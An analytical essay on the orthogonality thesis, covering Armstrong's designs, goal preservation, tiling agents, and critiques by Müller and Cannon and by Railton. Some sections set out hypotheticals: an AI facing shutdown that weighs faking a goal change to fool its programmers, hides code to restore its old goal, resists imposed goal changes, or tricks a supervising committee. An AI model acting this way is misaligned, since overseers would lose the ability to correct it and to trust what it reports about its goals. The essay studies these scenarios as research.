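Yudkowsky tries to close this gap with a story about aliens who pay for paperclips. He argues that if someone working for the money can find the plan that makes the most paperclips, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake should be able to find it too.

A common objection is that a paperclip maximizer would have no curiosity, so it would neglect electromagnetism and fall behind agents that enjoy physics. Yudkowsky replies in the Arbital entry that the objector is claiming to know a better way of making paperclips than the agent does. If studying electromagnetism leads to more paperclips, a sufficiently capable agent will see this and study it. Similarly, people paid by aliens to make paperclips would still grow food.

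This reply works best for agents that are already very capable. A weaker agent often can't tell which research will be useful, so it might do better by being directly curious than by calculating the value of every experiment. But designers could give a paperclip maximizer the same curiosity as a habit, so curiosity need not be its only final goal, or even its main one.

Armstrong described a way to turn an agent that pursues a goal under threat into one with the goal built in. Someone with a gun to their head will put all their intelligence into the gunman's project, though their only final goal is to survive. Armstrong proposed combining the roles of gunman and victim in one machine. A simple subroutine measures progress towards *G* and punishes or erases the rest of the program if there is too little. The rest can be any human-level AI that cares above all about its own survival, and the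 machine as a whole then pursues *G*.

The subroutine doesn't need to be clever, but it must measure *G* correctly, and a sufficiently clever victim might fool it. Armstrong concedes that a related design, in which a committee of human-level AIs supervises a superintelligence, fails if the superintelligence can trick any committee.

His oracle argument depends less on control. An oracle is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, including what would happen if someone took a particular action. A human-level AI with goal *G* could ask it about possible actions and take the one that would best serve *G*. Together they would amount to a superintelligence with goal *G*. Anyone who thinks this is impossible must believe that only agents with certain goals can make excellent forecasts, and that they would lose this ability if their goals changed.

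The oracle would have to search for plans as well as judge them. A plan with 30 yes-or-no choices has about a billion versions, and asking the oracle to judge one per second would take 34 years. Still, an oracle that could find the best plan for curing malaria would presumably also accept a request for the best plan for making paperclips, unless its builders had prevented this.

### The number of possible minds, and whether 2 + 2 = 5

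An older argument relies on the number of possible minds. If a mind's design takes a million bits to write down, there are 2^1,000,000 possible designs, so a claim that at least one possible mind has a certain property has that many chances to be true.

The Arbital entry considers the objection that the argument proves too much, because among so many possible minds, surely some believe that 2 + 2 = 5. Perhaps some do, but they might be weak, needlessly complicated or unlikely ever to exist. A sceptic can say the same about minds that want paperclips. The entry accepts that for such a sceptic, the number of possible minds supports at most a very weak form of the thesis. Yudkowsky still values the argument because it helps people stop imagining AI as a strange new kind of person.

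A commenter made the same point with circular preferences, where an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The vast number of possible minds also seems to support the possibility of a brilliant agent with these preferences, yet such an agent might keep trading one thing for another forever. Yudkowsky agreed that the number of possible minds could not settle the question, and said that the later arguments for the thesis don't support circular preferences.

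The planner argument is stronger because it gives a reason why goals differ from beliefs. A planner that believes 2 + 2 = 5 will order two boxes of wire, then two more, and expect to have five. The false belief makes its forecasts less accurate, which hinders it whatever its goal is. Replacing its goal, *U*, does not change how accurate its forecasts are.

Evidence also affects an agent's beliefs and goals differently. An agent that thinks the sky is probably green has a reason to correct that belief, because accurate beliefs help it reach its goals. But no sensor reading would give a paperclip maximizer a reason to want something other than paperclips, at least in a design of this kind. Whether an agent would change its goals after reflecting on them is a separate question.

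Planners that accept any utility function *U* are standard in the theory, but nobody has described an otherwise effective planner that accepts any answer to 2 + 2 as an input. Still, the comparison shows that counting possible minds cannot establish the thesis without an account of how those minds work.

### When computing power is limited

An unlimited agent such as AIXI can consider everything, but every real agent must choose what to learn and think about, and its goals affect those choices. Its forecasts therefore depend partly on *U*, and a programmer who replaces *U* may find that the agent lacks the forecasts needed for the new goal.

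The ideal designs are far from practical. According to the Arbital entry, the most advanced designs in early 2017 for agents that can reason about themselves needed computing time that grew doubly exponentially with the size of the statements they considered. For example, 2^(2^*n*) grows from 16 when *n* is 2 to more than 10^77 when *n* is 8. Yudkowsky demands that critics explain why only the benevolent designs could become practical. This is a fair challenge to someone who says all AIs will turn out kind. But a critic could instead argue that the shortcuts needed to make an agent practical will favour some goals over others, without knowing in advance which ones.

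There is good evidence that efficient agents fit their knowledge to their goals. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that an agent with limited capacity should model only what matters for its own planning. They count two models as equivalent for a purpose if both produce the same updates to the agent's estimates of how good each situation is. As the number of purposes grows, fewer models serve all of them, until only a perfect model is left.

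In a world with ten states and four actions, a full model of how each action changes the state has 360 independent numbers. If the model has to work for only five independent ways of valuing the states, the bound that Grimm and colleagues proved allows it to be wrong in up to 200 dimensions without affecting the agent's planning. If it has to work for ten, every number in the model has to be right. They also showed that fitting a limited model to the world as accurately as possible can miss a model that would have been perfect for the agent's purpose.

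In practice, a planning program's model can be fitted so closely to one goal that it is of little use for anything else. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and Atari games, plans with a model trained to predict values relevant to winning. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that this model was poor at predicting how well unfamiliar strategies would do. Even for MuZero's own behaviour, the model's errors grew quickly the further ahead it predicted. Replacing MuZero's goal would therefore not produce a program equally good at pursuing the new one.

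The essay *orthogonality is expensive* generalizes from cases like this. It distinguishes being able to design an AI for any goal from being able to change an AI's goal while it is running. Full planners allow such changes, but planning everything from scratch takes so much computation that engineers usually train habits and value estimates for particular tasks, and these may be useless for another task. A reader replied that being able to design an AI for any goal had always been the core of the thesis.

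The reader is right, and this affects how much the evidence counts against the thesis. An AI trained to make paperclips can neglect medicine, and one trained to cure diseases can neglect metallurgy. Because of specialization, a single agent that is ready for every goal is inefficient, but each specialist may still be efficient. Specialization defeats only the quick proof, in which one takes an efficient AI with a good goal and simply replaces the goal.

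Some learned agents can be given a new goal with a modest amount of extra computation. In zero-shot reinforcement learning, an agent first learns how its world works without any reward, and then has to perform a new task immediately. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a family of methods in which the agent learns a quantity *M* for each policy, separately from the reward *r*, and then picks the policy with the highest value when *M* and *r* are combined. This is close to the planner's formula, with *M* in the role of the forecasts and *r* in the role of *U*. The method can find the best policy for a given reward only if that policy is already in the agent's set.

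*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a test by Touati and colleagues on a standard set of simulated control tasks. They trained agents on large collections of recorded movements without rewards. To set a new task, they labelled a small number of situations with rewards, and the agent worked out the task from those. It performed about 80 per cent as well as leading methods trained fully on the task. The method covers only rewards that the agent can express as weighted sums of features it has learned, and simulated movement is far simpler than running a company. But the result shows that an agent whose goal can be swapped doesn't need anything like AIXI's resources.

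### Christiano's possible counterexamples

In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano suggested several ways the thesis could fail for efficient agents, without claiming that any of them was true.

In one scenario, a powerful agent contains many internal processes, some of which are good mainly at spreading themselves. An agent with a fixed purpose has to put effort into suppressing them. An agent that only wants to expand its influence could put in less effort and let its character shift with competitive pressure. Competition may or may not favour such agents, but an agent with a fixed purpose would have to suppress these processes even if it had no rivals.

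In another scenario, the most useful algorithms are built to optimize the agent's own sensory data, as AIXI does with its reward. Redirecting them towards goals in the outside world might use up a constant fraction of the agent's resources, however advanced it became. An agent built to make real paperclips would then always be less capable than one built to maximize the reading on a paperclip counter.

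The last example is about the goal's complexity. The literal thesis seems to need large internal computations that are mostly independent of the agent's goals. If only 0.0000001 per cent of the agent's storage holds information about the goal, for example, the goal can't directly guide the agent's smallest decisions. If behaviour at every level had to reflect the goal, a more complex goal would need at least slightly more work. The agent could instead store a short pointer to the goal, such as "I want whatever is written in that envelope", but even the pointer might be longer than the simplest goals.

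*beliefs are chosen to serve goals* returns to the point that small minds can't hold every goal. A worm with 302 neurons can't want a job, because it has no concept of one, and some concepts will be too complex even for a superintelligence. A reader replied that a goal's conceptual complexity is part of the difficulty of the goal itself, and the claim is only that building an agent to pursue the goal adds no further difficulty. This answers the worm example, but if a complex goal also makes the agent's internal organization less efficient, that would be an extra difficulty of the kind Yudkowsky said would count against him.

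Simple goals may also require extra computing power. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that a paperclip maximizer needs it to keep translating the everyday idea of a paperclip into its changing understanding of physics. But benevolent goals refer to people, health and freedom, which look harder to translate.

How much these handicaps matter depends on their size. In Christiano's toy race between two projects, a 5 per cent productivity handicap barely changed the odds, but under the same formula, handicaps quickly become serious as they grow.

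| Productivity compared with rival | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 95% | 48% |
| 80% | 41% |
| 50% | 24% |
| 10% | 0.9% |

A small handicap matters more if luck averages out. If each project's luck varied independently across 100 rounds and the project with the higher average on the logarithmic scale won, the 5 per cent handicap would cut the handicapped project's chance of winning to about 30 per cent.

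Christiano warned that people can easily convince themselves that one approach to AI is 10 per cent as effective as another when it is really 0.0001 per cent as effective. This was one reason he preferred a stricter test than Yudkowsky's 95 per cent. The model leaves out everything else that could decide such a race, including cooperation, so the figures are useful mainly for comparing handicaps.

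### Which versions the argument establishes

The argument makes a very strong case for the possibility claim. It describes how an extremely capable agent could have a strange goal, and nothing in it suggests that better forecasts would require a different *U*. It fails for goals that are too large to represent or that have no best policy, but these exceptions don't rule out a paperclip maximizer. The argument also doesn't prove that what holds for unlimited agents holds for physical ones, as Armstrong acknowledged about the AIs that people could actually build.

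The argument gives weaker support to the claim that an odd goal adds no extra difficulty. Working out how to make paperclips does seem to be the same search problem whether an agent is paid for them or wants them, and efficient agents can specialize in odd goals as well as sensible ones. But nobody has shown that all goals are equally easy to build into an efficient agent, and Christiano's examples suggest several ways they might not be.

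The argument doesn't support the independence claim. The fact that a planner accepts any *U* doesn't show which *U* it will get, just as a radio's ability to receive any station doesn't show which stations people listen to. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* criticizes Armstrong's paper for moving from theoretical possibility towards a stronger claim of this sort.

For the training claim, the argument gives a reason for caution. If developers gave a planner a bad *U*, improving its forecasts would only make it better at pursuing the wrong thing. But developers don't usually write a *U* for a neural network. Training simultaneously shapes what the network knows and what it tends to pursue, so whether its goals improve along with its capability depends on how training works.

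## Whether a reasoning agent would change its own final goal

A programmer can give a planner the goal of making paperclips, but a highly capable AI might be able to rewrite itself later. If careful thought led every such AI to drop paperclips for something better, the possibility claim would fail for any AI that can modify itself. The usual answer is that an agent judges a change of goal by the goals it has at the time, as it judges any other action, so it nearly always rejects the change.

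### Gandhi and the pill

Yudkowsky's example in Arbital is Gandhi, who doesn't want anyone to be murdered. Someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi knows what the pill does and refuses it, because he expects that he would commit murder if he took it. Promising him that he would be content with his new desires wouldn't change his mind. By the same reasoning, a paperclip maximizer would refuse to become benevolent, because a benevolent version of itself would make fewer paperclips.

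If *U* is the agent's present goal and *V* is the proposed one, the agent switches only if

> E[*U* | switch to *V*] > E[*U* | keep *U*]

An agent deciding whether to change its final goal uses its current utility function, *U*, to compare the outcomes of keeping and changing it. Suppose an agent that wants paperclips expects to make 1,000 of them if it keeps its goal, or 10 paperclips and 5,000 thumbtacks if it comes to want thumbtacks instead. It keeps its goal, because it would value the thumbtacks only after the change, and *U* ranks 1,000 paperclips above 10.

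Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, calls this the finality argument and gives a second version of it. To justify replacing its final goal, an agent would have to appeal to a higher goal, and by definition there isn't one. He points out that the argument inspires hope as well as fear, because an AI whose final goal was to serve humanity would keep that goal just as persistently as one whose final goal was to make paperclips.

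Bostrom considers preserving final goals, in a sense, a more fundamental instrumental goal than survival. A program that can copy itself has little reason to preserve any particular copy, as long as something keeps pursuing its goal. He applies the argument only to final goals, since a paperclip maximizer will change its instrumental goals whenever it learns of a better way to make paperclips.

The argument applies only if the agent can foresee what a change would do. Gandhi might well take the pill if someone told him it was aspirin. The argument also doesn't rule out changes that others impose, though it gives reason to think a capable agent would try to prevent them.

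In wireheading, an AI that seemed to want some result in the world tampers with the internal meter that records its progress, so it appears to have changed its final goal. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that such an AI wanted a high reading all along and its designers misunderstood it. That is plausible for wireheading, but explaining away every apparent change of goal like this would make it impossible to test the claim that reasoning agents keep their final goals.

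### What research on tiling agents has shown

Gandhi can predict roughly what he would do after taking the pill, but an AI that designs a more intelligent successor can't predict the successor's every move. It has to trust the successor to pursue the same goal by means the AI has not thought of. Researchers who study "tiling agents" look for conditions under which such trust is justified. Demski (2024), in *Seeking Collaborators*, explains that a set of properties "tiles" if agents that have them, and whose successors have them, will never choose to modify them away.

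Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied the problem in 2013 using formal logic. Imagine an agent that acts only when it has proved that an action is safe, and that wants to build a successor with the same rule. Before building it, the agent must establish, for every action *a*:

> If the successor proves that *a* is safe, then *a* is safe.

If the successor reasons from the same axioms, the agent must prove that anything provable from those axioms is true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, rules this out. A consistent system of the relevant kind can prove "if *P* is provable in this system, then *P* is true" only for statements *P* that it can already prove. The agent could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor could approve only one with still weaker axioms, and so on.

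Researchers have found ways around the obstacle. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the original work included two infinite sequences of agents. In each sequence, every agent can justify activating the next, and no agent's reasoning power falls below a level fixed at the start. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) showed that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents reason about themselves, and proposed two logics that avoid the problem.

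Trusting a successor without a reason causes a different failure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes agents that put off a task forever because each expects its future self to do it. It adds that existing results covered only limited kinds of agent, such as satisficers, which accept any outcome above some threshold. A paperclip maximizer always prefers more paperclips, so it isn't a satisficer.

Demski has since lost interest in the proof-based approach and works with probabilities. In a theorem by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, the agent uses updateless decision theory, which means that it chooses a policy for every situation in advance. According to *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, the theorem shows that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if its beliefs are coherent and it is logically omniscient, meaning that it already knows every consequence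 of its beliefs. No real agent is logically omniscient. The same research note tries to replace omniscience with learning, so that the average benefit the agent sees in modifying itself shrinks towards zero over time. This result still needs assumptions about how the agent learns and about either the structure of its choices or how thoroughly it explores.

Demski describes tiling results as "very theoretical" and far from offering useful advice about real systems. Most existing decision theories fail the test because an agent using one would choose to rewrite its own decision procedure. Rewriting it need not change what the agent wants. A paperclip maximizer might change how it makes decisions because a different method produces more paperclips.

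The research gives the orthogonality thesis some support, because its designs for self-modifying agents leave the choice of goal open. According to Arbital, there is "no hint" in this work that the thesis is false. The logical obstacles arise when agents reason about their own reasoning, so a benevolent AI would face them as much as a paperclip maximizer would. But the results don't show that every goal remains equally stable in a powerful agent with limited computing power.

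According to Arbital, Christiano gives a significant probability to only some goals being stable when a reasoning agent reflects on them, though this isn't his leading hypothesis. For example, an AI that retrains its own parts might be able to supervise them properly only if its goal concerned its sensory data. Goals that are good for people could then be among the unstable ones. This instability would refute the claim that giving an agent a particular goal adds no difficulty beyond that of achieving the goal.

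### Bostrom's four exceptions

Bostrom lists four kinds of situation in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals.

One reason an agent might change its final goals is to signal to others. If it is losing profitable deals because nobody trusts it to keep its side of the bargain, it could make promise-keeping one of its final goals and let its partners inspect the change.

Other agents may also have preferences about what the agent wants. A paperclip maximizer has a reason to become an opera lover if its owner will buy it a second factory only once it loves opera.

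An agent's final goals may also refer to its own goals. For example, it might have the final goal of becoming an agent motivated by compassion. It would then want to change itself as part of pursuing that goal.

The last exception arises because storing a goal takes memory. Suppose part of an agent's goal applies only in a situation with a one-in-a-billion chance of arising, where it would be worth a million paperclips. Keeping that part is worth a thousandth of a paperclip on average, so the agent should delete it if it could gain more by using the memory for something else.

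These cases are consistent with the principle that an agent judges a change of goal by its present goals, which sometimes give it reason to replace them. But an agent can often get the same benefit more easily by acting as if it had a new goal. Bostrom makes this point in a footnote about agents that treat their own choices as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will choose. Such an agent might adopt a final goal of helping the others, but it could also just decide to help them each time. Acting as if it had the goal is no longer enough when others can tell whether it really does.

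### A paperclip maximizer that has to make promises

Miller and colleagues set out three conditions that would account for most cases in which an AI would want to replace its goal. The AI must expect that changing its goal would serve the old one better, it must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to observe its goal at least partly.

One argument begins with a story about a paperclip maximizer of human-level intelligence, whose programmers are likely to switch it off. It considers promising to look after their interests, but it would break the promise once it no longer feared them, and they would probably realize this. So it rewrites its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes, because it expects this to produce more paperclips eventually. Later it gives a third of the weight to humanity in general, to reassure everyone else. When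 it becomes powerful enough to turn people into paperclips, it no longer wants to do so.

Some invented figures show how the calculation works. If the AI openly keeps its goal, the programmers switch it off and it makes no paperclips. If it really changes its goal, it survives and makes 400,000. If it fakes the change, it makes a million if the programmers are fooled and none if they catch it. Faking then produces more paperclips on average than really changing whenever its chance of success is above 40 per cent. Miller and colleagues accept that a convincing fake would be better for the AI than a real change, and they expect other agents to look for evidence that is hard to forge. An AI might also change its goal but hide a program in itself to restore the old one later, though once changed it would have a reason to find and remove that program.

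An agent that changes its own final goals would not necessarily choose kinder ones. Suppose two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one changes itself so that it would hate to receive less than $80, it can expect the other to give way, unless the other has made the same change. An AI might also alter itself to make its blackmail threats more credible, or to become immune to blackmail.

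Even honesty can put an AI at a disadvantage. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is weak will destroy it, one who knows it is strong will leave it alone, and one who is unsure will only raid the fields. If everyone knows the AI can't lie, the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak, so the AI loses the castle half the time. If everyone knows the AI might lie, the attacker remains unsure and only raids the fields.

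Changing goals repeatedly is risky too. In another example, a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer become allies, and each changes its goal to value both products equally. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. By their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks are worth more than all the lost paperclips, so they agree. The former paperclip maximizer has made two reasonable decisions and now wants to rid the universe of paperclips. It could have protected itself by committing in advance to refuse any later change that was worse by its original goal, but the thumbtack maximizer would then have had less reason to trust it.

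Miller and colleagues could have presented these cases simply as exceptions to goal preservation. They count them against the orthogonality thesis because the decision to change usually depends on intelligence. A duller paperclip maximizer might not realize that its promises were worthless. They therefore split the thesis into a strong and a weak version:

Under the strong version of the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal in any environment. The weak version requires only that each such combination be compatible in some environment.

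The strong version fails in an environment full of watchful rivals, because a clever AI there wouldn't remain a pure paperclip maximizer. The weak version still holds, because an AI far more powerful than everyone around it doesn't have to worry about how they treat it and can keep whatever goal it has. An AI with a few powerful neighbours would probably make some changes to its goal. Miller and colleagues expect fierce competition to change goals much more, which raises the separate question of what competition selects for.

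The weak version is close to the possibility claim, so the argument does not count against that claim, but it does count against the independence claim. Among AIs that can read one another's goals, a highly intelligent one would be more likely to have goals shaped for bargaining. Its intelligence would give little reason to expect goals that are good for people, since the AI in this scenario gives some weight to people's interests only because they can still switch it off and check what it wants.

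### People who change their deepest aims

People seem to be a counterexample to goal preservation. Totschnig describes someone who devotes years to a political cause and then gives it up for family life. Bostrom mentions people who don't particularly like children but decide to have one, expecting to love their own child for its own sake. These parents choose to acquire a new final goal, and few people would call them irrational.

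Bostrom suggests that the parents may already have wanted to become people who care about someone else in this way, or may have wanted the experience of parenthood, which brings the new goal with it. Totschnig reconstructs a more general defence, which is that such people never had a truly final goal. Evolution and society gave them competing motives, and they act on different ones at different times, but a properly designed AI need not have this conflict. Totschnig finds this partly convincing, but he thinks people also change direction because they come to see the world and the source of value differently. He cites the physicist Max Tegmark's suggestion that readiness to change goals may grow with intelligence.

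The first of Dung's two replies to the objection is that humans' final goals may be basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen. Reasoning doesn't stop people from needing to breathe, and an AI's desire for paperclips could be just as basic. This reply makes human goals look stable by leaving out most of what people say they live for. It is hard to believe that someone who goes on hunger strike for a cause values it only as a means to food and air. People also take drugs to suppress their appetites, which comes close to changing a drive, though they may do it to stay alive.

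Dung's second reply is that people and AIs may differ. In reinforcement learning, developers choose a reward function, and training makes the system better at earning that reward. He argues that the source of the system's goal is therefore separate from its ability to reason, which may not be true of people. He points to game-playing AIs that became very good at collecting points by moving in circles endlessly. This is a better reply, but he leaves open whether training on such a wide range of rewards could also produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence. Game-playing systems also never had to consider whether to keep their goals, so their persistence is weak evidence about an AI that could consider this.

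Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, treats "the messy case of human motivations" as one of four challenges to the theory, and finds the criticisms far from conclusive. The human case does limit what the argument can predict. An agent with one clear final goal has a strong reason to protect it, and the possibility claim needs only agents like that. If an AI has a jumble of motives, some of them may favour changing others, and the argument doesn't show which motives will prevail. So it can't be used to forecast a trained AI's behaviour without evidence about how that AI's motives are organized.

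### Keeping a goal while becoming more capable

A commenter on Arbital objected that the Gandhi example shows only that self-modifying agents will try to preserve their preferences, not that they can become arbitrarily powerful while doing so. The commenter again used the example of an agent with circular preferences, which might keep trading one thing for another forever. If the agent protected those preferences, it would be stable, but they could limit how powerful it became.

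The commenter is right that goal stability and capability are separate. A paperclip maximizer that refused every upgrade it couldn't prove safe for its goal would keep that goal but might remain weak. In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky described a similar way orthogonality could fail, in which no efficient agent with a single overall goal could become very large or improve itself. Christiano said this was roughly one of the things he had in mind.

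Such a limit would favour agents that don't care how upgrades change them. It would not by itself favour benevolence, since an AI devoted to human welfare would have to check its upgrades just as carefully as a paperclip maximizer. Defending the no-extra-difficulty claim would require showing that a paperclip maximizer can verify its successors about as easily as an agent with any other goal, and the tiling results are still too idealized to settle that.

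## Whether intelligence includes judging one's own goals

A paperclip maximizer keeps its goal because it judges every proposed change by how many paperclips would result. Some philosophers doubt that an AI clever enough to endanger humanity would judge its goal only this way. People can ask whether their goals are worth having, so a more intelligent mind should be able to ask this too. If asking changed its goals, the orthogonality thesis would hold only for a narrower kind of intelligence that excludes this ability.

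### One word with two meanings

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard case for catastrophe as follows:

1. People could realistically build a superintelligent AI, and it would be out of their control.
2. An AI with any level of intelligence can have any goal.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, such as a risk of human extinction.

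They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In premise 1 it means general intelligence, the kind humans have but more of it, and in premise 2 it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. They conclude that "the argument is now invalid since the premises use different notions of intelligence".

One could answer that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon reply that premise 2 would then be true only of the instrumental part. The rest, including the ability to reflect on goals, might still affect which goals the agent ends up with.

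Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, premise 2, the orthogonality thesis, looks doubtful. A person brought up to count grains of sand could think about it and decide to do something else, and Müller and Cannon see no reason why a superintelligence couldn't do the same.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, premise 1 looks doubtful. AlphaZero plays chess and Go better than any human being, but it is no threat to anyone, because it considers nothing beyond the board. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined a chess computer that becomes dangerous after it works out that it would win more games if it had more computing power and nobody could switch it off. To work this out, it has to think about more than chess moves. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who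 looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may choose to lose a battle to win the war. They argue that an AI able to think this broadly should also be able to ask whether winning at chess matters.

For example, they imagine a vastly improved Go program. According to the usual story, it could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing everyone to improve its chances, but it couldn't think that stabbing people hurts them, or that some things are more important than Go. They find this line between possible and impossible thoughts arbitrary.

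### Being able to reconsider a goal and wanting to

Two replies deny that the orthogonality thesis distinguishes instrumental from general intelligence. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that an AI needs only instrumental intelligence to be dangerous. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal and thinks it might sometimes do so. But it would need a standard for comparing goals, and the standard it has is its present goal.

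He distinguishes two senses in which a thought can be accessible to an AI. The AI has weak access to a thought if it can consider whether the thought is true, and strong access if it can also conclude that it is true. A superintelligence has weak access to every thought that people can have. Greater intelligence can reduce strong access, since a more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude, for example, that the moon is made of green cheese.

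The Go program might therefore consider whether killing everyone has "negative utility" and decide that it doesn't. If the phrase means "fewer wins at Go", killing everyone doesn't have negative utility as long as the number of wins stays the same. If it means "more suffering than pleasure", the program may agree that killing everyone has negative utility and still go ahead, because it isn't trying to prevent suffering.

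Dung makes a similar distinction between moral reasoning and final goals. A superintelligence might write better ethics papers than any philosopher and still not care what it ought to do. It could probably reconsider its goal but might have no motive to change it, just as Gandhi would have no motive to take a pill that made him want to kill people.

Readers of the online forum LessWrong also objected to Müller and Cannon's argument, in the comments on *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* One reader described what caring only about Go might be like. In the reader's example, everyone you know is in a secret prison, and you are in a simulation full of characters who feel nothing. The prisoners go free if white wins a certain game of Go, but they will all be tortured forever if black wins. You would happily bribe the simulated opponent, and you could understand the thought that some things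 matter more than Go without being moved by it. The example shows how someone could think broadly about ethics and still put one game above everything else. It doesn't prove that a mind could want Go victories for their own sake, because this person has a humane reason for wanting white to win.

Another reader offered AIXI-tl, a version of the ideal planner AIXI with limited computation, as an example of a superintelligence that would never abandon its goal. Müller and Cannon had already pointed out that such designs cannot revise their reward functions, so AIXI-tl doesn't show that an agent could reflect on its goals and keep them. It does suggest that an agent could outwit people without being able to revise its goals. Refusing to call AIXI-tl generally intelligent for that reason would not make it less dangerous.

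### Restating the case for danger

The ambiguity disappears if the argument lists abilities instead of using the word "intelligence":

1. People may build an AI that is far better than they are at prediction, planning, engineering and persuasion, and they may lose control of it.
2. An AI with these abilities could have a final goal that leads it to kill everyone.
3. Therefore, building such an AI could lead to human extinction.

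Both premises now concern the same abilities. The discussion on LessWrong also prompted a change to the first premise, which is now only that people may lose control. A reader had objected that most people who worry about AI don't think it would definitely escape control, and one of the paper's two authors granted that the argument perhaps doesn't require that certainty.

An AI that is good at persuasion would know a great deal about what people consider right and wrong. It would also have to widen its frame, as Müller and Cannon say. But for an agent with one clear final goal, the line between considering new methods and reconsidering the goal isn't arbitrary. An AI whose goal is to win at Go has a reason to consider bribery, because bribes can help it win, but it seldom has a reason to consider giving up Go.

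The objection applies more strongly to an AI without such a goal. Häggström suggests that people change their goals more readily than a paperclip maximizer would because they are confused about what they want, not because they are more intelligent. A trained AI with several conflicting motives might be confused in the same way.

Häggström also admits that part of his defence is circular. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a paperclip maximizer couldn't discover a worthier goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that an AI that did so would never really have had paperclips as its final goal. This answer assumes that such stable final goals are possible, which is one of the points the critics dispute. The critics could be right if moral truths exist and knowing them motivates every sufficiently intelligent agent, but that is a separate argument.

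Häggström credits Armstrong with a middle position, in which reflection might lead an AI's goals towards one of several stable endpoints, instead of leaving almost any goal in place or always leading to the same one. A LessWrong reader gave the example of an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist, who could both become more intelligent without changing sides. Someone who believes in equal concern for all beings but eats meat might have to give up either the belief or the meat. If AIs were like this, the possibility claim would be too broad for those that reflect on their goals. Knowing how capable an AI was could then help to predict its goals, though some of the stable goals could still be terrible.

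Müller and Cannon go too far in concluding that there is not yet a sound argument for existential risk from AI, because the restated argument avoids the fault they found. They also grant that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage, perhaps on a catastrophic scale. Their criticism is more useful against anyone who treats premise 2 as a forecast.

### Learning ethics along with everything else

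A more moderate objection is that becoming intelligent may tend to make agents moral, even though an amoral superintelligence is possible. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, the philosopher Peter Railton (2020) proposes a "root connection" between learning to respond well to evidence and learning to respond well to ethical considerations, such as whether an action hurts someone. If the two abilities develop together, removing one could seriously impair the other, which would not happen if engineers had added ethics to a finished mind as a separate part.

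Railton's main example is childhood. Infants have to trust adults before they have any proof that adults are reliable, because otherwise they could never find out whom to trust. In their second year, children try to help a stranger who is struggling with a task, without encouragement or reward. Two-year-olds working alone are reportedly about as good at solving problems as chimpanzees of the same age. But they spontaneously work together and share what they get, which even adult chimpanzees don't do. Railton thinks this cooperation made language and culture possible, and therefore most of what people now call human intelligence.

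Railton adds that children who understand other people's thoughts and feelings better tend to get on better with their peers, even after researchers control for other abilities. Brain-imaging studies suggest that moral judgement relies heavily on a network that also handles memory, imagining the future and working out what others are thinking. He cautions that it is too early to say definitively what the brain does in moral judgement.

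These findings are better evidence about moral understanding than about moral motivation, because a swindler also needs to know what other people believe and want. Railton acknowledges that people with "Machiavellian" personalities can be intelligent and do well for a long time by exploiting others, but he replies that exploiting a community that shares knowledge is different from building and sustaining one. In experiments where people decide whether to trust each other with money, Machiavellians are more likely to play selfishly, but Railton says no known human community mostly plays this way. Similarly, he expects self-driving cars to learn faster if they share their data than if each keeps its data to gain an advantage.

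This is a good argument about communities of agents with different goals. It has less force for one AI that can already read the results of human science, or for a million copies of a paperclip maximizer, which could trust one another completely because they all want the same thing.

Dung's distinction between ability and motive doesn't fully answer Railton. Dung says that a critic of the thesis must show that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities, and that this argument doesn't try to. Yet Railton's account of infants comes close to showing this, since he argues that children need curiosity, trust and a readiness to cooperate in order to learn, and these are partly motives. He hasn't shown that machines need them too. Language models, for example, learn about human values from text, without growing up among people.

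### Intelligence and antisocial behaviour in people

Railton also cites evidence from psychopathy, a personality disorder marked by callousness and a lack of remorse. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, who developed the first formal criteria for it, thought psychopaths were usually cleverer than average. According to *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample*, later research has not convincingly shown this. Railton cites studies in which psychopaths had serious problems with attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad consequences, including for themselves. These problems help explain why they struggle to stick to long-term plans.

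Psychopathy has a real but very small negative relationship with general intelligence. In *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, personality disorders, & conduct problems*, Sanchez de Ribera, Kavish and Boutwell (2018) combined 105 correlations covering 27,094 people. The correlation between intelligence and psychopathy was −0.07. It was −0.13 for antisocial personality disorder and −0.11 for conduct disorder, a diagnosis for young people who persistently break rules or harm others.

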